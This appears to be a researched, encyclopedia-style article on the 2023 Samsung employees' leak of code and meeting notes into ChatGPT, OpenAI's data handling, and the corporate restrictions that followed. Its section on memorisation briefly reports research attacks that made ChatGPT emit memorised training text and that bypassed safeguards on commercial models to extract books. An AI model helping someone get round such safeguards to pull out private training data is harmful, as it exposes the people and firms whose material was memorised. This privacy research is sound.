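# The 2023 Samsung ChatGPT leak and company restrictions on generative AI

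## Three employees put confidential material into ChatGPT, March 2023

In March 2023 three Samsung Electronics employees put confidential company material into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Two pasted in source code and the third pasted in the record of an internal meeting. A Korean business magazine reported this on 30 March, and English-language outlets reported it within days. Samsung restricted generative AI tools in May 2023, as other large companies were doing, and in June 2026 it decided to give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's edition for organisations.

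### What OpenAI could do with a prompt

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so a user's browser sends each prompt to OpenAI, where a model generates the answer. Once an employee pastes a file into the chat window and presses enter, the file has left the company, regardless of what OpenAI does with it.

In the 14 March version of its *Terms of Use* (2023), OpenAI promised not to use text that developers sent through the API, an interface for building its models into other software, to improve its services. It reserved the right to use text from anywhere else, including the ordinary ChatGPT website, unless the user filled out a form to opt out. By default, then, OpenAI could train later versions of its models on ChatGPT users' prompts and answers. Samsung's chip division had opened access to ChatGPT three days before the date of that version, but an update of 1 March had already made the same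 distinction, according to a CNBC report that appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI no longer relies on API customer data to train ChatGPT*.

The form covered only training. Gizmodo's *Oops* (April 2023) quoted OpenAI's warning that it was "not able to delete specific prompts", which was also its reason for telling users not to enter sensitive information. The article also says that OpenAI keeps the data unless users opt out, but this confuses storage with training, since nothing in the opt-out clause required OpenAI to erase anything. OpenAI's page of common questions, *What is ChatGPT?*, still gave the same answer about single prompts in 2026. People could also read what users typed. ForkLog's *Samsung employees disclosed company secrets to ChatGPT, reports say* (2023) quoted the page's April 2023 wording, which said that OpenAI's "AI trainers" might review conversations.

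Other clauses in the March terms drew less comment at the time but would have concerned a company lawyer. The confidentiality section required users to protect OpenAI's confidential information but did not require OpenAI to protect theirs. OpenAI also limited its liability to the greater of 100 dollars or what the user had paid for the service over the previous twelve months, so the limit for an engineer on a free account was 100 dollars.

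The risk of putting confidential material into ChatGPT was publicly known. On 14 March, David C and Paul J, technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations in *ChatGPT and large language models* to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots. They wrote that the provider can see each query, stores it, and will "almost certainly" use it for development at some point.

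### The chip division opens access

Samsung Electronics reorganised into two main divisions in December 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *CE·IM Division Integrated Set Division Renamed 'DX (Device eXperience)'*. Device eXperience (DX) makes finished products such as phones, televisions and home appliances, and Device Solutions (DS) makes semiconductors. Until March 2023, Samsung blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces because it feared leaks of confidential information.

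The DS division lifted its block on 11 March. Jeong Doo-yong (2023) reported in *Concerns turned into reality*, an exclusive for the Korean business magazine Economist Korea, that the division wanted all executives and employees to keep up with a change in technology. The change affected DS directly, since generative AI runs on semiconductors. Samsung had already held an online seminar for all its executives on ChatGPT and the future of generative AI on 22 February, where Vice Chairman Han Jong-hee stressed the subject's importance. The Register later added productivity as a motive, which is plausible but is not in Jeong's report.

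The only safeguard Jeong mentions at this stage is a written notice telling staff to be careful about internal information security and not to enter private information. By his account, DS put no limit on what employees could paste, and he describes no training before the opening.

The DX division, which makes phones and appliances, kept its block on ChatGPT that March. Jeong gives no separate reason for this. Perhaps the division still feared leaks and had no incentive comparable to the AI chip business to outweigh that fear. Many English accounts wrongly describe Samsung as a whole lifting a ban on its employees.

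### What the three employees pasted

Fewer than 20 days after the opening, Samsung had counted three leaks: two of equipment information and one of the contents of a meeting.

The first employee was running a program that downloads data from a database of semiconductor equipment measurements when it produced an error. The employee copied all of the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a solution. This sent the program to OpenAI, but nothing in Jeong's description suggests that the measurements went with it. The loss was still not trivial, because code of this kind usually contains the names of tables and fields, and carelessly written code may also contain server addresses or passwords. Jeong does not say what this code contained.

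The second employee also pasted source code into ChatGPT, in this case all the relevant code for identifying yield and defective equipment, and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. Yield is the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. It largely determines whether a chip factory makes money, so manufacturers guard the figures closely. This looks like the more sensitive of the two pieces of code, because a program that identifies defective equipment must contain some rule for what counts as defective. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung fab workers leak confidential data to ChatGPT* described the code first as "test patterns" for finding defective chips and then as "test sequences", and explained how much money shorter sequences could save. But a test sequence is something a manufacturer runs on a chip, whereas Jeong described a program concerned with yield and faulty equipment. Gizmodo reported that the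 employee was looking for a fix for the defective equipment itself.

The third employee recorded a meeting on a smartphone and turned the recording into a document with Clova, an app from the South Korean internet company Naver. The employee then put the document into ChatGPT to get minutes. (Tom's Hardware reports that the aim was a presentation.) The confidential content therefore passed through Naver's service before it reached OpenAI's. Samsung's count, as Jeong reports it, covers only what went into ChatGPT, and there is no sign that anyone at Samsung treated the Naver step as a leak. Jeong does not give the subject of the meeting.

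All three employees were using ChatGPT, which their division had just unblocked, for ordinary work that it does fairly well. Their mistake was entering confidential material. No account gives the length of the files, the days on which the employees sent them, or whether any of the three had filled out OpenAI's opt-out form, all of which would help in judging the damage.

### The 1,024-byte cap

Samsung told DS staff what had happened and repeated its warning in stronger terms. In a notice, it explained that anything entered into ChatGPT goes to an external server and stays there, and that the company cannot get it back. Samsung also opened an inquiry into the employees involved, said it would discipline them if necessary, and threatened to block ChatGPT on the company network if a similar leak occurred. As an emergency measure, it limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes.

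The cap allowed 1,024 characters of plain English text or program code, because each character takes one byte. That is about 25 lines of code at 40 characters a line. A Korean syllable takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, so the cap allowed 341 syllables, or a little over a minute of speech at roughly five syllables a second.

The 1,024-byte cap makes sense given the three cases. Two employees had pasted whole programs and the third had pasted the text of a whole meeting, all of which were probably too long to fit. Employees could still get help with a single function or the wording of an email much as before.

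The cap could not stop anyone from sending a second prompt. A 500-line program at 40 characters a line would take about 20 prompts. An hour of talk, at the same five syllables a second, is 18,000 syllables and would take more than 50. The tedium probably does deter people who only wanted to save time, but ChatGPT takes account of earlier messages in a conversation, so a patient employee could still have entered a fair amount piece by piece. Length is also a poor guide to sensitivity, since a password or a yield figure fits into a few dozen bytes.

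Jeong does not explain how Samsung enforced the limit. A filter on the company network seems most likely, because Samsung threatened to block ChatGPT on that network next. Such a filter would not have affected employees using their own phones on a mobile connection. The limit on ChatGPT prompts also did not apply to Clova. In May, when DX banned generative AI outright, DS still allowed it with a limit on characters or data size, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Announces Internal Work Support Solution, Banning ChatGPT Use*.

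### How far the account can be trusted

Almost everything above about the three cases comes from one article in Economist Korea. The magazine has no connection with the British weekly *The Economist*, but several English reports credited the story to "The Economist" or just "Economist", which made it seem more authoritative. Jeong names no source. He quotes Samsung's internal notices and describes the leaks as the company had identified them, so he had probably seen a notice to staff or spoken to someone who had. A Samsung official he asked would not confirm the leaks, calling them an internal matter. CIO Dive, which published one of the more faithful English summaries of the three cases, got no response from Samsung, and Gizmodo got no immediate reply.

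Other reports offer some support. In early April, *Korean companies scramble to issue guidelines for ChatGPT over data leak fears* (Baek, 2023, The Korea Times) reported that Samsung had posted a message about misuse of ChatGPT on its internal bulletin, and that managers had trained workers on how far they could use it. It did not describe any leak. In May, Samsung told the news agency AFP that its new ban followed instances of "misuse" (*Samsung bans use of ChatGPT for mobile appliances staff*, The Jakarta Post, 2023). The best evidence is a Samsung memo that Bloomberg reported on that month, in a story carried by Taipei Times (2023). According to the memo, engineers had leaked internal source code by uploading it to ChatGPT, though Bloomberg could not establish what the code covered.

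There is strong evidence for the source-code leak, because Samsung described it to its own staff in writing. The details of the two programs are not well supported, and the evidence for the meeting is weaker still. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023), in The Korea Herald, reported three cases, but that number may have come from Economist Korea. The Asia Business Daily mentioned an upload of internal emails, which does not appear in Jeong's report. This could be a garbled version of the meeting case or a separate incident, and neither outlet published enough to tell which.

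The sources also disagree about when the leaks happened. Bloomberg and Jo placed them in April. But Jeong's article came out on 30 March, so the cases in it must have happened by then, and The Asia Business Daily also put the source-code upload in March. The most likely explanation is that later reporters mistook the month the story spread for the month of the leaks.

Other errors began in the article itself or arose when it was reported in English. According to a summary line under Jeong's headline, equipment-measurement and yield data went "intact" to American companies, but the body of the article describes only code and a meeting. CGTN's *Samsung finds chip-related data leak due to use of ChatGPT* (2023) repeated the claim about data, and The Register repeated it in substance. Jeong also stated as fact that the code had gone in as "learning data" for OpenAI. OpenAI's terms permitted it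 to train on prompts, but they are not evidence that it trained on these.

Many English-speaking readers read the article in machine translation. Dissent (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality*, posted extracts on DataBreaches.net on 8 April, labelled as Google's translation. Korean sentences often leave out the subject, and in one English version the first case switches from "an employee" to "I copied all of the problematic source code", as though the engineer were speaking to the reporter. That may be why ForkLog wrote that an employee "admitted" copying the code. Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident* presents employees of the division as the magazine's sources, although Jeong's article contains no interview with any of them.

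The most serious distortion appeared on 4 April, when Clarke (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT leaking Samsung chip secrets is iceberg's tip* that the chatbot had "started sharing" Samsung's confidential information. Clarke cited the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, which had drawn on Korean media. Jeong had reported that material was entered into ChatGPT, but not that any of it reached another user, which would have required OpenAI to do much more with the prompts than receive them.

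## What could happen to the material once OpenAI held it

Once the code and the meeting record were on OpenAI's servers, people outside Samsung could have seen them in four ways. OpenAI's staff or contractors could have read the chats. OpenAI could have trained a model on them, and the model could have reproduced the text for another user. A software fault or a thief could have exposed the stored chats, or a court could have ordered OpenAI to hand them over. Most of the alarm in 2023 was about training, the route that required the most steps.

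### Reading by staff and contractors

OpenAI warned users in 2023 that its trainers might review conversations. Under OpenAI's current rules for consumer accounts, authorised staff and outside service providers may look at chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve the company's models. OpenAI says it logs all such access.

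Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, which can include a whole conversation, then summarises what the user wants and rates several generated answers. Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the chats through a filter meant to remove personal information, though it concedes the filter misses some. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action over the practice, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

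Cox describes the practice in 2026, and the operation in March 2023 may have been much smaller. But a filter of this kind would have done little to protect Samsung at any date, because a program that identifies defective equipment can be highly confidential without containing anyone's name or address. A reviewer might well have seen from a comment or a server name that the code was Samsung's. To do harm, the reviewer would also have had to understand its value and break a duty of confidentiality. Someone at OpenAI or a contractor may well have read one of the three chats, but it is much less likely that a competitor learned anything from it.

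### From a stored prompt to another user's screen

OpenAI certainly stored the chats, at least for a time, which was the first step toward training on them. It would also have had to select them for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says only that the company "may" use consumer chats. If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. The share of chats from March 2023 that went into training is not public.

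The next stage is filtering. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but it does not mention trade secrets, so filtering offered Samsung little protection.

The effect of training depends on how OpenAI used the chat. In the work Cox describes, contractors rate answers, so training pushes the model towards better answers and uses the prompt mainly as the question. A model trained this way is less likely to learn to write out the prompt. But two of the Samsung employees had asked ChatGPT to repair or optimise a program, and a good answer to that request repeats much of the program.

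Finally, another user would have to get the text out of the model. A large body of research covers this step.

### What language models memorise

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues call a passage extractable if the model completes it word for word when given the text that preceded it in the training data. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model produces it when given the first four words.

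This test makes extraction easier, because the tester already has the first half of the text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) therefore call memorisation found this way "discoverable" and reserve "extractable" for text that an outsider can obtain without access to the training data. A competitor seeking Samsung's code would be such an outsider.

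In an early study of memorisation, usually dated 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 with short strings from the internet and searched Google for the output. They identified by hand only about 600 memorised passages from a training set of 40 gigabytes.

For the 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues had the training data itself. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and which learned from an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile. The researchers took passages of 50 to 500 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. They gave each model everything except the last 50 tokens, about 25 words, and checked whether it supplied those exactly. Three things made a match more likely:

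- **Repetition.** Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the data. The model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of passages that occurred 100 times, when it had 150 tokens to go on.
- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of completed passages by 19 percentage points.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of preceding text and 65% after 450.

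These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. As a control, they tested GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and the ones it completed were mostly number sequences and stock phrases. So GPT-Neo had memorized most of the passages it completed, and a small share were predictable without memorization.

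An open-source licence is easy for a language model to memorise because programmers copy it unchanged into thousands of projects. Carlini and colleagues found such licences among the passages that all their models could reproduce. A function that one engineer pastes into one chat is much less likely to be memorised. They concluded that text inserted once "is rarely memorized", at least by models of the size they tested, and the infrequent passages that the largest model did complete tended to be easy to continue. In a program like Samsung's, the easy parts would be the loops and database calls that any programmer might write. The threshold at which a machine counts as defective would be much harder to predict, and it is also the part Samsung would want to keep secret.

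There are two reasons for caution. ChatGPT's models were probably far larger than 6 billion parameters, and Carlini and colleagues expected larger models to memorise passages repeated only a few times. An engineer debugging a program may also paste slightly different versions of it repeatedly, so much of the same code may appear more than once. Removing duplicates before training can reduce memorisation. In one comparison, a model trained on deduplicated data memorised 1.2% of passages that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times, compared with 3.6% without deduplication.

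### Extraction from ChatGPT and later commercial models

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT, using the model gpt-3.5-turbo. Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the web. They then found an attack that made the model abandon its usual chat behaviour, and with $200 worth of queries they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. The longest, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. Others contained copyright headers from code, short fragments of JavaScript, a bitcoin address and personal details of dozens of people.

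The bitcoin address shows that a model can memorise a random-looking string, and secrets such as passwords also look random. But the researchers confirmed each passage by finding it in nine terabytes of public web text. That method could not have confirmed a passage from a private chat, so the study provides no evidence either way about prompts like Samsung's. It does show that a chatbot's good behaviour in normal use is a poor guide to what the model has memorised.

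Commercial models have continued to leak training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, supplying a short opening passage each time. Their best runs on the first *Harry Potter* novel recovered 95.8% of the book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to bypass the safeguards. The novel is among the most widely copied modern texts, and the team mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised, but most of their experiments still recovered 10% of a book or less.

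Models also reproduce code. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions almost verbatim. However, those solutions come from public software projects, so they are more like the licence than like Samsung's program.

In everyday use, ChatGPT seems to reproduce its training text very rarely. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told a court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions of news articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. The figure comes from a defendant arguing its case. However, news articles circulate far more widely than an engineer's code, so the code would probably be reproduced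 even less often.

### Text that a model has seen only once

Experiments on text that a model rarely sees in training mostly suggest that Samsung's material would be hard to extract. The open language model Apertus was trained on texts repeated between 1 and 128 times, then tested on whether it would reproduce them. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation at any of these frequencies, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. However, the model's training included a safeguard against memorisation, so the result does not apply to a provider that trains without one.

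A model can also memorise a passage but be so unlikely to produce it that no user would realistically see it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared how likely a model was to produce passages from its training data with how likely it was to produce similar passages it could not have been trained on. For 50-token passages from books, a probability above a threshold somewhere between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ was enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the passage. At 10⁻²¹, a user would need about a thousand billion billion attempts, on average, to see the passage once. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

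*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models and datasets, and repeated text raises them, so they don't measure Samsung's risk.

The meeting record raises a different problem because its value lay in what people said rather than in their exact words. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models very often learn facts from documents without memorising any of the wording. A model trained on the record might, in principle, have learned a production target and revealed it when asked a question, and a search for copied text would miss this. That seems unlikely after a single exposure, but experiments on word-for-word memorisation cannot rule it out.

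### The bug of 20 March 2023

In March 2023, a bug unrelated to training caused ChatGPT to show some users other users' data. OpenAI took the service offline on 20 March, nine days after Samsung's chip division opened access to it, because some users could see titles from another active user's chat history. OpenAI said the first message of a newly created conversation might also have been visible if both users were active at about the same time. The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

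The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used to fetch user data from temporary storage. Many requests shared the same connections. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it, even if that request came from a different user. A change that OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March sharply increased the number of cancellations.

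The bug could have shown Samsung's material to a stranger more directly than any other route. People who want help with a program tend to paste it into their first message, which is the message OpenAI thought the bug might have exposed. But the timing makes this improbable, because the nine-hour window ran from 5 p.m. on Monday to 2 a.m. on Tuesday in South Korea and missed most of the office day. The dates of the three chats are unknown. An employee would have had to start the chat in those hours, and the misdirected reply would then have had to contain that first message.

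The bug is still a good reason not to judge the risk by training alone. Opting out of training would not have helped, because the bug affected chats that OpenAI held to run the service. Opting out would not protect those chats from theft either, although no account of the Samsung case reports a theft. Deleting a chat does help, since OpenAI now says that it removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's account and identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

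### Court orders

The legal exception became important in May 2025, when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a lawsuit that The New York Times had filed in December 2023 against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for training on its articles. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of the API. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, and API customers whose contracts provided for no retention. OpenAI no longer had to keep new data after 26 September 2025, but it still held some user data from April to September 2025.

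The order probably made little difference to the Samsung chats. By the time of the order, OpenAI had most likely long since erased any chats the employees deleted in 2023, and any they hadn't deleted were still in their accounts.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a later demand that could have included the Samsung chats. It was for a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, a period that includes March 2023. The sample excluded business customers, but OpenAI did not yet sell a business edition of ChatGPT when the Samsung employees used it. The Times had originally demanded 1.4 billion chats. If the pool was at least that large, each Samsung chat had at most a 1 in 70 chance of selection, and the chance that the sample included any of the three was at most about 4%, and probably much lower.

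Selected conversations would not have been published. OpenAI said it would remove identifying details and sensitive information such as passwords, and that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their consultants would have access. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the company was complying with the order while it appealed. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, reportedly with so much blacked out that the court called it unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*).

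Сизов also reports the publishers' allegation that, before the Times sued, OpenAI had already gathered about 78 million anonymised chats in an internal database, which it used to measure copyright infringement. This allegation matters more for Samsung because, if it is true, copies of some 2023 chats existed outside users' accounts, where deletion might not have reached them. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the publishers asked the judge in July 2026 to penalise OpenAI for hiding evidence. The main question in the case, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, was still open in November, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

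### Claims that the code changed hands or resurfaced

Under OpenAI's March 2023 terms, users kept ownership of their input and gave OpenAI permission to use it, and an engineer was very unlikely to have transferred ownership of Samsung's code by pasting it into a website. Tech Newsday's *Samsung accidentally leak codes through ChatGPT* (2023) wrongly stated that Samsung's information had "now become OpenAI's intellectual property" because ChatGPT retains what users enter. The main legal danger was that Samsung could lose trade secret protection, because the law generally protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, and OpenAI had made no promise of confidentiality.

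The code was "in the wild" in the sense that it had left Samsung's control, but no evidence has appeared that it circulated among outsiders.

Clarke made the strongest claim, that ChatGPT had shared Samsung's data with other users, but the article gives no example of such an answer and names no user who received one. The dates also make the claim less likely. A model's parameters stay fixed until the developer trains and releases a new version, so the model does not learn from one user's prompt and pass it on to the next user. OpenAI would have had to collect the chats, train on them and release the new version in the 24 days between the division allowing access to ChatGPT and the article's publication.

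No public evidence shows that OpenAI used its right to train on the material, or that any of it later appeared in an answer to someone else. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Samsung Employees Leak Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Raising AI Confidentiality Concerns*, says that the system "stored this data for training", but that sentence comes from an AI-generated summary and cites no evidence.

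The lack of reports that the code has resurfaced offers limited reassurance, because hardly anyone outside Samsung could recognise it. Samsung could test whether a model completes a program when given the first half, but that would mean sending the code to OpenAI again. Even a match would not prove that the model had been trained on an exact copy. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from a model's training data and retrained it from scratch, and the new model still completed a significant share of them word for word.

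## Samsung's ban and restrictions at other companies, 2023

On Friday 28 April 2023, a month after Economist Korea reported the leaks in its chip division, Samsung told staff in its other main division, DX, that they could not use generative AI tools on company equipment from 1 May. DX makes phones and appliances. The ban, announced in a memo, covered ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, according to *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023).

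### What the memo required

Sources give different dates for the memo. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) says that staff learned of it on Monday 1 May. But Kim and The Asia Business Daily both give 28 April, and a longer copy of the Bloomberg story in Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, quotes a Samsung representative confirming that the memo went out "last week". Monday was also Workers' Day, a holiday for most company employees in South Korea. Bloomberg probably mistook the day the ban began for the day Samsung announced it.

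Bloomberg said the ban covered company-owned computers, tablets and phones, and Samsung's internal networks. The sentences that Jo and the news agency AFP quoted from the memo mention only company computers. The quoted wording differs between outlets, so the memo may have had more than one version, or reporters may have translated the same Korean text differently.

Samsung could not block ChatGPT on employees' own devices. It asked employees who used such tools there not to enter company information or personal data. Anyone who broke the security rules faced discipline "up to and including termination of employment".

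Aju Daily quoted the fullest version of Samsung's reasons. The company repeated from its March notice to DS that it could not retrieve what employees typed, and added that the material would be used for training and might appear in answers to other users. Samsung was right that it could not retrieve the text, but its concern about other users' answers was much weaker, since a model is unlikely to reproduce text that it has seen only once. Training was also becoming easier to avoid, because OpenAI had announced an "incognito" mode in the week of the memo that let users exclude their chats from it. This addressed only part of Samsung's objection, since OpenAI would still keep those chats for a time to check for abuse.

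The memo also cited an April staff survey in which 65% of respondents saw a security risk in using generative AI at work. The Asia Business Daily and Jo both say that the respondents came from DX, so Aju Daily was wrong to report the figure as about 65% of Samsung's employees. The reports do not give the number of respondents or the exact question. In any case, the result is weak support for a ban, because many people would see a security risk in a tool and still want to keep it.

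Samsung called the restriction temporary and set no end date, saying it would last until the company had found a secure way to use the tools. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) presents the temporary status as a later clarification, based on a revised memo that Samsung gave to Fortune by 4 May. But the text of 28 April that Kim quotes already contains the words "temporarily restricting". The revised memo was softer in tone and acknowledged that generative AI could affect future innovations and, through them, decisions about products and marketing. According to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), DX staff worldwide were to get ChatGPT Enterprise a little over three years after the restriction.

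### The ban fell on a different division from the leaks

The reported leaks happened in DS, Samsung's chip division, but a Samsung representative told AFP that the ban applied to mobile and appliances staff. This differs from the usual account, in which Samsung banned ChatGPT for the same engineers who had leaked code to it.

It is unclear how much the ban changed for DX. Jeong reported on 30 March that DX was still blocking ChatGPT, and none of the reports on the May ban mentions this. DX may have opened access in April, or the block may have covered only ChatGPT on office computers until the memo extended it to Bard, Bing and other devices. The Asia Business Daily reported that employees had been using generative AI to find information and work more efficiently, so at least some of them probably lost access to tools they had been using.

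Jo wrote that Samsung told staff in the DS division straight after the leaks not to use generative AI for work, but Jo most likely overstated a warning. Company officials told Kim that DS was "significantly curtailing" use without banning it entirely, and The Asia Business Daily reported only warnings and a limit on prompt size. In June, GPT Newsroom (2023), an anonymous blog that reposts news articles, still described a limit and no full ban. Samsung's own notice from March also threatened to block ChatGPT if another leak occurred, which would have been an odd threat to make to people it had already told to stop.

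The chip division kept its access in May even though it had leaked source code, while the division with no reported leak lost whatever access it had. Samsung did not publicly explain the difference. Perhaps the chip division's stake in AI, which had led it to open access in March, still outweighed the risk.

The source-code upload in the memo, which Bloomberg dates to April, was probably one of the March cases, which are often misdated. If the April date is right, the upload was a fourth leak. Samsung had said that it might cut DS off after another leak, and DS still had access in May, which suggests that there was no further upload in April but does not rule one out.

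### Restrictions at other companies, in order

Later accounts often treat Samsung as the company that started a wave of bans. The dates do not support this:

- **By January 2023, Amazon.** A company lawyer warned employees on Slack, a workplace chat service, not to give ChatGPT confidential information. Gordon dates such warnings to January. Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023) places the Slack discussion in the month before its own report, so the warning may go back to December 2022.
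- **By 22 February, JPMorgan Chase.** The largest US bank restricted ChatGPT for staff worldwide, as CNN (2023) reported.
- **By 24 February, five more banks.** Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023) lists recent bans at Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo.
- **March, POSCO.** The South Korean steelmaker put a ChatGPT app on its internal network, according to Kim (2023), in *POSCO to develop internal-use AI tool to replace ChatGPT*. Employees could use ChatGPT only through the company's own platform.
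- **By early April, SK hynix.** Samsung's South Korean rival in memory chips had blocked ChatGPT on its internal network, and employees needed security approval to use it. Baek does not say when the block began.
- **1 May, Samsung's DX division.**
- **By 19 May, Apple.** The company restricted some workers' use of ChatGPT and of GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft-owned tool that helps write code. Gordon (2023), in *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT*, attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal document and sources at Apple.
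- **End of May, LG Electronics.** LG told staff that it would block public chatbots through its intranet and open a corporate version of ChatGPT there instead, as Kim (2023), in *LG Electronics blocks access to generative AI in company*, reported.
- **By mid-June, Google.** The company warned employees about chatbots, including its own Bard, according to NYSSCPA (2023), the New York State society of accountants.

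These measures differ in strength. Amazon and Google issued warnings. Some English reports on the Samsung memo say that SK hynix and POSCO had "banned" or "prohibited" chatbots. That overstates SK hynix's restrictions and is wrong for POSCO, where staff had an approved way to use them. SK hynix has since begun to follow Samsung in adopting ChatGPT, according to Asia Business Daily's *Following Samsung, SK hynix to Adopt ChatGPT*.

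### Whether Samsung set them off

The American restrictions of January and February came before Samsung's chip division opened access to ChatGPT on 11 March, so Samsung cannot have caused them. The banks' reasons were fairly routine. A person familiar with JPMorgan's decision told CNN that it followed from the bank's compliance limits on third-party software rather than any particular incident. Citigroup's block came under similar rules, according to Business Insider's *Goldman Sachs and Citi are reportedly restricting employees' use of ChatGPT* (2023). Bank of America added ChatGPT to a regular reminder about unauthorised apps such as WhatsApp. Banks have to keep records of business communications, so they already had a procedure for software they did not control.

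Amazon's reasoning was much closer to Samsung's. In messages quoted by Futurism, an Amazon lawyer told staff that their prompts might become training data and that the company did not want ChatGPT's output to resemble its confidential information. The lawyer said Amazon had "already seen instances" of close resemblance. This is poor evidence of a leak through ChatGPT, which had been public for only weeks, hardly long enough for employees' prompts to have shaped a new version. More likely, the model had learned from similar material on the web or had given a standard answer to a standard programming question.

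It is harder to tell whether the leaks influenced the South Korean companies. POSCO introduced its app in March, and Jeong's article did not appear until 30 March, so the company almost certainly planned the app without knowing of the leaks. SK hynix could have acted before or after the article. Baek described South Korean companies "scrambling" to write guidelines in early April, only days after the story broke, which suggests the leaks had some effect. But the companies in Baek's article pointed to overseas firms that had blocked ChatGPT. On that evidence, the earlier American bans influenced South Korean companies, quite possibly including Samsung.

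After the memo, reporters regularly mentioned Samsung when covering other companies' restrictions, but I know of no company that gave the leak as a reason for its own. Gordon's article on Apple mentions the leak as background, and Apple did not immediately answer Fortune's questions. Kim's article on LG also mentions Samsung as an earlier example, but LG had already told employees to keep company and customer data out of ChatGPT. The most direct link is from August 2025, when Hyundai Motor and Kia blocked external AI models. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Blocks ChatGPT, Employees Voice Concerns Over Work Efficiency* says the carmakers wanted to avoid an accident like Samsung's. That explanation is the reporter's, and the Hyundai official quoted in the article mentions only the general risk of leaks.

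Other events that spring could have prompted the same decisions. On 20 March, a ChatGPT bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and Italy temporarily blocked the service over privacy concerns. The Samsung leak probably made the danger easier to explain to a board because it involved a famous company and a specific mistake, but that is a much smaller role than starting the wave of restrictions.

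A list of famous companies is also weak evidence of how common restrictions were. The consultancy Gartner surveyed human resources leaders in March 2023, and HRD, a trade magazine for that profession, reported that 48% were still working out their guidance on ChatGPT and 34% planned to issue none. If those answers exclude each other, at most 18% had finished a policy, and only some of those policies would have been bans. The survey may have missed some blocks, since an IT department can block a website without human resources. Even so, most employers apparently had no settled rule in the month of the leaks.

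### The case for a ban and the case against

The best argument for a ban was that a written warning had not prevented the March leaks in Samsung's chip division. Samsung could not recall a prompt after an employee sent it or hold OpenAI to confidentiality, so it made sense to stop employees from sending prompts at all.

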